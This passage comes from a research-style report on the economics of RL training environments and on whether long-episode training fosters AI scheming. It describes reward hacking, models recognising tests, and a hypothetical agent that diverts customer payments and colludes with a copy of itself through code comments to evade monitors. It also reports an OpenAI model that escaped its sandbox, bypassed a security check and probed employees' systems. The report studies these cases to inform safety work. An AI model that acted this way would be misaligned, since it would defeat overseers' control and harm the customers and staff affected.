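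The software must also start each attempt in the same state, because otherwise a booking from one attempt could change the right answer in the next. Developers often run the software in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and start a fresh copy for each attempt. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot's systems can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

SemiAnalysis also describes how the SWE-rebench team turned public code into a collection of coding tasks for training. They began with about 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a project. They kept accepted changes that had a good description and came with tests, then used a language model to work out how to install each project. Finally, they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if the change fixed every failing test and broke none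 that had passed. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original number.

### Why graders limit quality

Running the tests in this way confirms that the correct fix passes, but not that wrong fixes fail. As a result, a wrong fix could earn full reward on about 30% of the tasks that Liu and colleagues audited. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) as a key measure of quality. An agent might search the web for a published solution, or look through the project's stored history for a later version with the bug already fixed. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for such shortcuts.

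Builders also have to get the difficulty right. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2.5% success rate, the chance of seeing at least one success is

8 attempts: 1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 18%

64 attempts: 1 − 0.975⁶⁴ ≈ 80%

Hard tasks therefore need large groups of attempts, which makes each one expensive to train on. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and to check, the builder needs another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A copied website can be used to train several generations of models, but the tasks set on it become too easy as the models improve.

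Having an expert solve a task costs more the longer the task takes. If an engineer charges $100 an hour, a one-hour task costs $100 and a task that takes a working month costs about $16,700. A grader for a month of work also has to check far more than a grader for one bug fix.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. For instance, a company has to make sure that its contractors are not just having a language model write the tasks. A researcher at an AI company complained that sellers often offer model-written copies of websites that are buggy and useless for training. According to Greenbot's *Silicon Valley turns to virtual environments to teach AI*, Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta, said in 2025 that even the best public environments typically need serious modification before they work. Sellers of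 carefully made environments benefit if buyers believe that quality is scarce, but the complaints are more credible because researchers on the buying side made the same ones.

### Prices and the size of the market

In January 2026 SemiAnalysis put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. At that price, even 500 would cost only $10 million. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Most single tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a few cost $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much, and other companies then have to build or buy something similar.

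The best-known figure for total spending is much larger. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That report doesn't show what Anthropic went on to spend. Greenbot described the discussion as a plan to invest the money in 2025, which is firmer and sooner than what The Information reported. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A billion dollars a year would be about 6% of that annual rate, although the computing figure includes the cost of serving customers.

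Companies that sell training data, environments and expert labor report very fast growth. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train and test models, raised $750 million in November 2026 at twice its October 2025 valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) gives a revenue figure from Mercor's chief executive and an estimate of the value of Surge, a rival. Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and environments, said its annual revenue rate had risen from roughly $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

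Companies that specialise in environments are smaller. Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications, had grown from $1 million in annualised revenue in late 2025 to more than $60 million, according to one unnamed person cited by The Information. Halluminate, which sells finance environments, counts four leading US AI companies as customers, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026).

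| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | close to $1 billion (January 2026) | about $24 billion (November 2026) | belief of SemiAnalysis; estimate by Forbes, via NDTV |
| Mercor | $3 billion gross (November 2026) | $20 billion | chief executive's claim, via NDTV; completed funding round |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million (September 2026) | $3.5 billion | company statement; completed funding round |
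| Fleet | over $60 million (2026) | about $750 million | one unnamed source; talks still under way |
| Halluminate | tens of millions (October 2026) | not given | company statement |

Annualised revenue is sales over a short period scaled up to a year. Fleet multiplies its latest quarter's sales by four, so it had sold roughly $15 million of environments in three months. Mercor's $3 billion is one month's sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve. Mercor's figure is gross, so it presumably includes payments to its experts, and it also covers much besides environments.

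SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. If 35 companies each sold as much as Fleet, their sales would total about $2.1 billion a year, but most probably sold far less. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion, much of it probably went to its own staff or to large suppliers such as Surge.

Valuations are even weaker evidence of spending, because they reflect what investors expect. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* is about a company with only $30 million in orders.

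Sellers have an interest in large numbers, which attract investors and staff. So do some people at the AI companies that buy environments. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the investors in one environment company. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic probably wants many suppliers so that competition lowers prices, and notes that a lively market attracts investors who subsidise the product. By contrast, Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said in 2025 that he was "short on RL environment startups" because competition was intense and research moved too fast for them to serve AI companies well. He isn't a neutral judge either, since OpenAI is a large customer and is building its own data team.

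### What a task is worth

Greenblatt estimates what a company could reasonably pay for a task from the cost of training on it. He guesses that one long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 in compute, and that a developer makes 100 to 1,000 attempts:

low end: 100 × $0.10 = $10

high end: 1,000 × $1 = $1,000

He thinks it could be reasonable to spend an amount of the same order of magnitude on the task itself. He also estimates that a twentieth of what a leading AI company spent in 2025 could easily come to $1 billion. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, which is about what an hour of an engineer's time costs, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

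His price per attempt looks plausible for short tasks. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 costs $0.44 per task on the company's own benchmark, though that is the cost of using the model, not training it. Xiaomi's training costs imply a higher price of about $3.50 per attempt, if its $2.6 million paid for only the 30 RL steps on its timeline, with about 25,000 attempts in each. If the money covered more steps, each attempt cost less.

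The founders of Mechanize reached a higher estimate a few weeks before Greenblatt. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, value each million tokens at $15, the price xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. They reason that a company could sell the same computing to customers if it didn't use it for training. They assume 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts in each run and five runs that use the task:

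one attempt: 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $7.50

one run: 64 × $7.50 = $480

five runs: 5 × $480 = $2,400

On these figures, a company that saves money by buying a $100 task risks wasting $2,400 of compute. Erdil and colleagues argue that a shortage of either good tasks or compute wastes spending on the other. They consider tasks generated by programs less varied and less informative, and predicted that within about a year AI companies would rely on them less and pay a few thousand dollars per task. Erdil and colleagues sell handmade environments, so they would profit if buyers agreed.

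The figure of 500,000 tokens was also a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues put the average at about 100,000 tokens per attempt and expected it to grow fivefold in a year. At 100,000 tokens, the total is $480. Xiaomi's attempts in 2026 averaged only 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, though leading companies may use longer ones. The sale price is a fair measure of cost only if the company could sell the extra computing.

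Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of perhaps ten or more. He pointed out that companies also train on many small tasks, and that the prices they charge customers can easily be three times what the computing costs them. The $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain reported in January 2026 falls between the two positions. Many companies were already paying more than the cheapest tasks would justify, but a few thousand dollars was not yet the usual price.

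Longer tasks change the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7's reconstruction of gotree, which would take an engineer weeks, cost $251, so $100 is a plausible price for one attempt at a task that takes a person a week or more. With the same number of attempts as before, the compute per task is

low end: 100 × $100 = $10,000

high end: 1,000 × $100 = $100,000

Greenblatt's rule would then justify spending $10,000 to $100,000 on a single task, enough to buy 100 to 1,000 hours of an engineer's time. With 1,000 hours, a builder could have someone complete a month-long project once as a check and still have more than 800 hours for building and testing, but 100 hours wouldn't be enough for the check.

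Longer attempts also reduce the number of tasks a company needs. At $10 to $1,000 of compute per task, a billion-dollar RL run would use 1 million to 100 million tasks. At $10,000 to $100,000 per task, it would use only 10,000 to 100,000. So a shortage in the number of tasks could ease as attempts get longer. But fewer tasks may also mean less variety, and in He and colleagues' experiments, variety mattered more than extra practice.

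Companies may be unable to spend heavily on training environments even where it is justified. Greenblatt expects them to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they have an established way to buy more chips but no comparable way to quickly produce more good environments.

### Ways around the shortage

Developers can build more environments by letting models do some of the work. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Cursor used Composer 1.5 to prepare codebases for training Composer 2. One agent studies a codebase, proposes ten commands that should run if everything is installed properly, and describes the expected output. A second agent receives three of the ten commands and tries to make them work. Cursor then runs the commands and compares the results with the description. If they don't match, the second agent tries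 again, and after five failures Cursor discards the environment.

In a trial on Celo, a large blockchain project, the agent had to install several other programs that the instructions barely covered. Its first attempt to start a test application failed. On its second attempt, it created a fake user account and got the application running.

This saves a lot of tedious work, but it produces only a codebase that runs, and someone still has to supply the task and the grader. The agents also invent missing parts, such as database tables, so three working commands don't prove that the copy behaves like the original. Discarding failures probably removes many of the most complicated projects, which might be the most useful for training on long tasks. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test that includes setting up software, compared with 47.9% for Composer 1.5, so Cursor expects it to prepare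 better environments for its successor. But a model that is better at installing software isn't necessarily better at writing graders that resist cheating.

Snorkel AI divides the work similarly. Experts design the scenarios, tasks and scoring guides, and models do much of the laborious checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will need automation and, for the foreseeable future, some human input. His company sells this combination, but Cursor's experience also suggests that models can take over the setup well before the whole job.

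Existing software can supply many more tasks. One method, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working code. A language model might write a subtle error into a function or undo a real fix, while a simple program might swap the two branches of a condition. Builders can also combine several bugs into a harder task. They keep a change only if it breaks at least one existing test. SemiAnalysis thinks leading companies probably use such bugs alongside tasks from real pull requests, and reports that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

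Creating more bugs in the same codebase adds tasks but little variety. Most of these tasks are repairs rather than long projects, although replication training could turn whole programs into longer tasks. Private code would add variety, and SemiAnalysis believes buyers are acquiring failed startups specifically for their code.

To build environments for office software, AI companies can work with the product's owner. Google owns widely used applications such as Docs and Sheets. Other companies depend on owners who may refuse. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents from its site.

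Developers can also train a model on real use instead of imitating a workplace, so that it learns from the same kind of work it will do for customers. Cursor, which trains Composer partly on customers' responses, can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. But a customer normally responds to one attempt at a request, not 64 attempts from the same starting point, so the developer can't compare attempts within a group as usual. The approach also works only for companies with many users, and only for jobs that people already give to agents. It would supply few month-long projects until customers trusted agents with them.

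Developers can also train models by imitation when reliable graders are scarce. They can train on one good demonstration of a task, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the leaders tend to be more interested in imitation than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to get working and demonstrations are easy to add to existing training. Imitation helps a leading company less when it wants its model to do work no existing model can demonstrate, because people would have to provide the demonstrations.

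### How a shortage would show

A company could test for a shortage of environments by training two copies of a model from the same starting point. It would train one copy with twice the RL compute on the existing environments, and the other with the original compute on twice as many environments. If the second copy improved much more, the supply of environments would be limiting the company's progress. Results from He et al. suggest that the second copy would improve more, but only for small models.

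Outsiders could look for a shortage of training environments by comparing the prices of similar tasks over time. If an ordinary bug-fixing task with the same checks became much more expensive, buyers would probably be competing for a limited supply. A higher average price might only mean that tasks had become longer or that buyers wanted better checks. Another sign of a shortage would be developers making more passes over old tasks, or moving chips from RL to pretraining because they had run out of good tasks.

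The sellers' growth is some evidence against a hard limit. Snorkel AI's revenue rate rose more than 17-fold in a year, which would be difficult if suppliers could not expand. But revenue also rises when prices do, and one founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making enough tasks of the required quality kept the founder's company from earning more. To settle the question, sellers would also have to publish how many tasks they deliver and how many pass the buyers' own checks.

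## Which features of training would show that the conditions for scheming are met

Even if companies find enough environments to train agents on month-long tasks, those agents may never scheme. No measurement of training can yet show that a model meets the conditions for scheming, and researchers disagree about whether longer episodes would make those conditions much more likely. Some measurements would still be informative, such as how long after an action its effects can still change the reward, and when in training a model starts to recognise that it is being tested.

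### Carlsmith's conditions in detail

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, a figure he admits comes from his gut. The estimate applies only to a model that is situationally aware, pursues its goals coherently, is somewhat better than people at its work, and was trained by ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Because the estimate already assumes long tasks, a forecaster can't raise it to allow for training on longer ones.

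He expects advanced agents that work on the live internet to become situationally aware unless developers try to prevent it. Knowing what they are helps them do their work, and they will come across the information anyway.

A model could develop a beyond-episode goal in two ways. The goal might arise by itself and survive because it leads to good enough scores. For example, a coding agent might develop the goal of making software reliable in general, which would earn nearly as much reward as the goal of passing the tests. Alternatively, the training algorithm might push a model towards such a goal because schemers score well. Carlsmith seriously doubts this, since the algorithm changes the weights in tiny steps and every step would have to raise the reward, but he can't rule it out.

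The timing of situational awareness also matters, so a developer would learn more from tracking it throughout training than from testing for it once at the end. Before a model has it, training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever the model gives up reward to pursue it. If the coding agent spends so long making its program durable that it runs out of time, it scores 0, and the update weakens whatever led it to do that. Once the agent understands how training works, it can avoid this penalty by passing the tests for the sake of its goal.

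The model must also believe that scoring well is a good way to gain power. In the usual account, it scores well so that training leaves its goals alone, and it expects those goals to be powerful later. Carlsmith finds neither part obvious. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts to scheme, which may change its goals, especially if they are not separate from its skills. The goals' chance of gaining power must also be high enough to outweigh what the model loses by waiting. In other accounts, models have such similar goals that it hardly matters which of them gains power, but Carlsmith considers several of these more speculative.

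### Why longer episodes might foster beyond-episode goals

Suppose an episode lasts a month. The reward for an action on the first day then depends partly on what happens four weeks later, so training penalises a model for ignoring those weeks, but not for ignoring the following year. As Carlsmith points out, no training process on Earth can penalise a model for not caring about distant galaxies trillions of years from now. A model that gives up reward this month for a benefit after the month ends gets a lower score. This is the most basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals, and Carlsmith thinks it applies equally to short and long episodes.

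He still thinks long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a schemer probably needs not only a new goal but also the habit of thinking about distant consequences and the skill to predict them, and training on month-long episodes would already have taught it both. More speculatively, a model trained this way may think more often about what happens after the episode, which gives it more post-episode outcomes to form goals about.

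Carlsmith also has a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about the next month or year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He doesn't know how to justify this. Simplicity doesn't obviously help, because a limit of five minutes isn't clearly simpler for a model to learn than a limit of a month.

Short episodes can also produce long-range goals. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants an agent to maximise the company's profit over the next year. The company doesn't have time for many year-long episodes, so it might let the agent work briefly and reward it if a judge thinks the work will raise profits. If this works as intended, the agent cares about the whole year's profit even though each episode lasted perhaps an hour, so the developer has deliberately given it a beyond-episode goal.

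Such a goal need not lead to scheming. If the judge is hard to fool, the agent may score best by pursuing profit without thinking about the judge. But the judge may also mistake one long-range goal for another. For example, it might see that a plan will probably make money in three years but miss that the plan will also harm other people, whereas a reward based on the actual results after three years could reflect both. A developer that cuts long attempts short and grades the unfinished work, as *KLong* did, moves towards training with such a judge if the grade depends on what the work seems likely to achieve.

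### Ability, goals and the rewards of deception

The worry about long training combines three claims: that it teaches models to plan over long periods, that it gives them goals about the distant future, and that it makes it useful for them to deceive their trainers. Any of these could be true without the others.

METR's task horizons are evidence that models are getting better at long tasks. Consequential scheming would require this ability, but the ability doesn't show what a model's goals are. A model can carry out a long plan because a user asked for it, just as a financial adviser can plan a client's retirement decades ahead without caring how it turns out.

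Deception can raise a model's reward within a single episode, so it isn't good evidence that the model has a goal beyond the episode. A grader that penalises only the lies it detects gives an undetected lie the same reward as an honest answer. Longer tasks probably let more lies go undetected, because the grader has more to check and the agent has more time to find what the grader misses. Carlsmith notes that in a month-long episode, a model that cares only about its score would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so raised its score before the month ended. Long episodes could therefore produce dangerous behaviour in a model that isn't a schemer.

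A developer could try to distinguish a reward-seeking model from a schemer by giving it the same chance to mislead its trainers in every trial, with the benefit arriving before the end of the episode in some trials and long afterwards in others. A reward-seeking model should not mislead them for the delayed benefit, but a schemer might, unless it suspected a test.

### Shah's argument and the replies to it

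Rohin Shah leads AGI alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself in an interview that 80,000 Hours published on 2 June 2026, he argued that scheming for power is plausible but not the default expectation. He accepted that companies could easily train deceptive models by accident. But he expected them to run RL over "a week or a month at most", and thought this would produce models that take every chance to get a high score by the end of that period. In his view, only a model with much longer-range goals would have a reason to take over the world.

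Wiblin, who conducted the interview, put the point more strongly in his show notes, where he wrote that companies currently run RL over a week at most. In the transcript, Shah makes a prediction and allows for a month. He gives no figures for any particular model.

Shah concedes that a model that learns to deceive on short tasks might later deceive to achieve long-term goals. He knows of no argument that rules this out, which is partly why he works on the problem.

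Critics reply that the limit will not last. Much of the most valuable work depends on remembering what happened months ago, and companies can't easily divide it into small pieces with separate rewards. They might therefore extend the period a reward covers to a year or even ten years.

Training on long episodes is difficult because it takes so much calendar time. Du and colleagues' fairly small run took 126 training steps. If each step had to wait for a week-long episode to finish, 126 steps would take almost two and a half years, and with month-long episodes more than ten. Running more attempts at once doesn't shorten the wait. Developers can overlap the steps, but then the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. So Shah is probably right that companies won't train mainly on year-long episodes before 2030, if by "year-long" he means calendar time.

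But at the rough rate used earlier, four times human speed, an agent working nonstop for a week does 672 hours of human work, or about four working months. Carlsmith notes that time for a model may differ from calendar time. If a model's goals reach as far ahead as the number of steps it has learned to plan, Shah's week may be long enough to teach it goals that span months of human work. If calendar time sets the limit, its goals would reach only a week ahead. Neither Shah nor Carlsmith has evidence that settles which is right.

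Another reply is that training doesn't limit how far ahead a mind can plan. A ten-year-old can have a thirty-year career plan, so people can evidently care about outcomes much further away than any reward they have learned from. The example weakens Shah's inference from short training to short-range goals, but it relies on an analogy with the human brain, which may learn very differently from a language model.

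### Whether reasoning stays close to pretraining

The human analogy can also be reassuring. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a forum post from 2025, suggests that people learn long-range skills mostly by reasoning explicitly, with little direct training from distant rewards. If models do the same, their reasoning may stay fairly human. The post puts the probability of scheming at about 15% for the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, allowing for measures that companies might take against it. A guess made in 2022, according to the post, might have been about 25%.

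According to the post, it is surprising that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows no sign of scheming in ordinary training environments, since the model knows a great deal about AI training, can reason at length about consequences and sometimes cheats on its tasks. The post's main explanation is that R1 learned most of what it knows in pretraining. A developer can turn the base model back into a reasoning model with a few megabytes of transcripts, but reproducing what pretraining taught it would take vastly more. R1's reasoning therefore still resembles human problem-solving, and people working hard on a mathematics problem are rarely scheming.

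The same weights produce the model's long reasoning and its answers, so a model that learns to behave well in its answers will probably have a similar character in its reasoning. R1 would gain little by scheming in order to score well, because it doesn't know how its graders work and learns faster by getting better at the task.

By Ord's figures, the rewards in R1's training contained at most 25 megabytes of information. A thousand times as much RL compute, spent on episodes of the same length, would raise that limit to 25 gigabytes, or about 0.5% of what R1's pretraining text contained. If the episodes were also 100 times as long, that compute would cover only a hundredth as many, and the limit would be 250 megabytes. For a given amount of compute, longer episodes may therefore leave a model closer to its pretraining, unless the developer gives it more detailed feedback than a single score.

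However, the post accepts that even a few megabytes of information would be enough to create a schemer with human-like reasoning, so its optimistic conclusion depends on what the rewards encourage. The most worrying environments would be those where a model has to guess what its developer hopes to find and then produce consistent evidence for it. Looking for such environments directly might be more useful to a developer than adding up RL compute.

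RL also might not remove scheming once it had begun. Carlsmith hoped that training would select against scheming because the extra reasoning it requires would lower a model's scores. The post gives a 75% chance that a model that started out scheming would still be scheming after as much RL as an early version of R1 received, even with a mild penalty for long reasoning.

One commenter objected that an OpenAI model had reasoned about its reward at great length in many environments, and that its situational awareness had risen sharply during RL. The post's author replied that these examples came from environments whose prompts pointed towards scheming. The commenter thinks R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden goals and doesn't work over long enough periods for its awareness to be a problem. If so, R1's behaviour is weak evidence about agents trained on much longer tasks.

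### What developers can measure

The table gives the most useful available measurement for each condition, along with two measurements that don't correspond to a single condition.

| What it bears on | Measurement | Latest reading | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | how often a model recognises a test | rose "dramatically" during RL in one OpenAI model, according to a commenter | a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and an honest model may recognise one too |
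| Beyond-episode goal | episode length | 110,000–150,000 tokens on average for MiMo-V2.6-Pro; undisclosed at OpenAI | a judge can reward long-range goals in short episodes |
| Beyond-episode goal | persistence of a goal across separately graded episodes | no standard test | a schemer can hide its goal, and an obedient model may keep following an old instruction |
| Scoring well as a way to gain power | whether a goal survives further training | no standard test | a goal may survive by chance, without any effort by the model |
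| Distance from pretraining | RL compute share | 10–200% for GPT-5, as estimated by Epoch AI | it doesn't show what the rewards taught, and it omits RL on a teacher model |
| Ability to carry out a long plan | task horizon | at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | it measures what a model can do, not what it wants |

No one has derived a threshold for any of these measurements. Carlsmith does not give an episode length at which beyond-episode goals become likely, and Shah's figure of a week or a month is a guess about what companies will do. An RL compute share of 100% has no special significance for scheming either.

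Testing whether an agent's goal persists across episodes comes closest to a direct test of a beyond-episode goal. A developer could give the agent two separately graded jobs and let it give up part of its score on the first to change something that matters only after both are over. If the agent did this repeatedly without instructions, reward-seeking would not explain it. If it did not, that would be much weaker evidence, because a schemer that knew it was in training would protect its score. Any test of a model's motives has this problem, so a developer should run such tests early, before the model can recognise them.

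### When task horizons would reach a month or a year

Only the task horizon has a long enough public record to extrapolate. If H is a length of task in human working hours and D is the doubling time in months, then starting from 16 hours in March 2026 the horizon reaches H after

t = D × log₂(H ÷ 16)

Task length would have to double about 3.4 times to go from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours), and about 7 times to go from 16 hours to a working year (2,000 hours).

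| Task length | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week | 4 months (July 2026) | 5 months (August 2026) | 9 months (December 2026) |
| 167-hour month | 10 months (January 2027) | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 2,000-hour year | 20 months (November 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

These dates are calculated from task horizons and don't predict how long training episodes will be or when a model might start to scheme. Even if a developer trained on whole month-long projects, an agent working at four times human speed would finish each in about 42 hours, well within Shah's week.

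The starting point is also uncertain, since METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. If it was higher, every date in the table moves earlier. Todd's extrapolation of 30 to 40 hours for late 2026 suggests later dates. Doubling every seven months gives about 35 hours in November 2026, while doubling every four months gives 64, so the last column looks most realistic if his figure is right.

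### What a safety case would add

A developer that can't show whether a model would scheme could still argue that training it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, worked out what one might look like for scheming. Several of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for this behaviour. They use "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith does, for any covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend, including after training. They divide the risk into three factors:

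P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Suppose a company wants the total below 0.1% and accepts that its model can scheme, so the first factor is 1. The third factor must then be below 0.4% if the second is 25%, or below about 0.7% if the second is 15%, so the disagreement over the second factor makes little difference to how good the company's safeguards must be. Balesni and colleagues warn that numerical estimates of these factors would very likely be poorly calibrated, and recommend the formula mainly as a way to organise the argument.

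The forecasts of RL scale and episode length are mostly relevant to the second factor. To argue that this factor is low, a developer would first propose a feature of training that might cause scheming, such as long episodes. It would then train models with and without that feature, preferably in a setting where signs of scheming are easy to detect, and compare the results. Finally, it would train its main model without the features that produced those signs.

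This works only if the developer has tested most of the features that could plausibly cause scheming, if finding no signs of scheming means that scheming is unlikely, and if results from small or weak models carry over to the main model. A developer that found signs of scheming after training on long episodes might still want to keep using such episodes for commercial reasons, because some skills may require them. It could try methods such as *Reasoning Cache*, which limit how far back each reward reaches, but it would have to test those methods the same way.

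Balesni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that arguments about a model's goals were too immature to be the main support for a safety case. They thought developers could use these arguments only to back up evidence that a model was incapable of scheming, or that safeguards would stop it from doing serious harm.

They illustrated this with an imaginary agent that can do six to eight hours of an engineer's work, which they expected to exist by early 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic's models suggest this forecast was about right. The agent prepares training data for other models, and it could alter payment addresses in that data so that a customer's money later goes to a wallet it controls. It is good at reasoning about scheming and carries out the attack about half the time when told to, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable of the attack.

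The developer turns to safeguards instead. A weaker model checks the agent's work and sends the most suspicious 0.5% to human reviewers, but it misses subtle attacks. A second copy of the agent's model is a better checker, but the two copies can signal to each other through patterns in code comments. The developer then adds probes to check the model's internal activity for signs of malicious actions.

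Balesni and colleagues also explain why a clean test record isn't enough. A schemer might take only one in 10,000 good opportunities to cause harm. If a developer ran 1,000 realistic tests, the chance of catching it at least once would be

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

With a million similar opportunities after release, it would act about 100 times.

OpenAI applied the idea of a safety case to model training in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company described full safety cases as an ideal to work towards and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

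OpenAI's first guidelines include one of the measurements in the table. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested and to set levels at which training must stop. The article doesn't give a level, and it mentions no limits on episode length or RL compute. A limit on test awareness could backfire if developers also trained models to stay below it, because models might learn to stop mentioning what they had noticed. The guidelines partly guard against this by hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks innocent.

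The other guidelines mainly concern cheating and containment. Under them, developers should remove faulty tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the grader, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically. Removing faulty tasks means that training rewards deception less often, whatever the model's goals. The guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's later use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought they would be a huge improvement on current practice if OpenAI fully followed them.

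OpenAI had already tried something like the small-scale comparisons that Balesni and colleagues suggested. While its largest planned RL run was on hold in August, OpenAI ran smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

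OpenAI also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. This removes one of Carlsmith's reasons to expect situational awareness, although models already know a lot about AI training from their training text. The company acknowledged that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring during training. A company with a safety case based on isolation and monitoring could lengthen its episodes without first finding out whether longer episodes give models beyond-episode goals.

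## What models trained for long tasks have shown so far

As companies train models with more RL, the models become more likely to notice when they are being tested and to act on what they think a grader wants. There is far less evidence that they develop goals that extend beyond the current episode, or that long episodes in particular cause these changes.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's model for long-running tasks disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, but OpenAI later suspended staff access to it after it ignored instructions and got around security restrictions. In one test, it had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Researchers told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way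 out of its closed-off workspace, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told the user what it was doing.

Both failures served an assigned task, and a schemer would normally hide a workaround, so they are evidence of persistence rather than a hidden long-term goal. OpenAI had designed its earlier tests for models that work for shorter periods, so those tests missed the failures. Its controls also checked one action at a time, and some of the failures consisted of steps that each looked acceptable.

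OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing systems.

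Training the model to remember instructions helped, so forgetting probably caused some of the failures. A model that broke rules for the sake of a hidden goal would have less reason to improve once it remembered them. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't compare the model with a copy trained on shorter tasks. The model's persistence could come from long episodes, more RL or greater ability.

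### Awareness of being tested

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, gives clearer evidence about the effect of more RL. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether models would deliberately withhold or distort relevant information, which they called a covert action and used as a stand-in for scheming. They also compared an early and a late checkpoint from a large RL run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was probably in a test of its alignment rose from 2% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one.

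Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, that this count was conservative. His team excluded cases where the model only wondered whether it was in a simulation, for example. By the same measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests 54% of the time.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traced the increase to part of o3's training. On difficult engineering tests, the model never wrote that its alignment was being tested, so it hadn't simply started to see alignment tests everywhere. But on both kinds of test, it did more of what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. Metagaming also increased on a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length,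 so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

Awareness of being tested affects the model's behaviour. When Hobbhahn's team removed this awareness from the model's written reasoning and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted it into reasoning that lacked it, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Later checkpoints may therefore behave better in tests than they would elsewhere.

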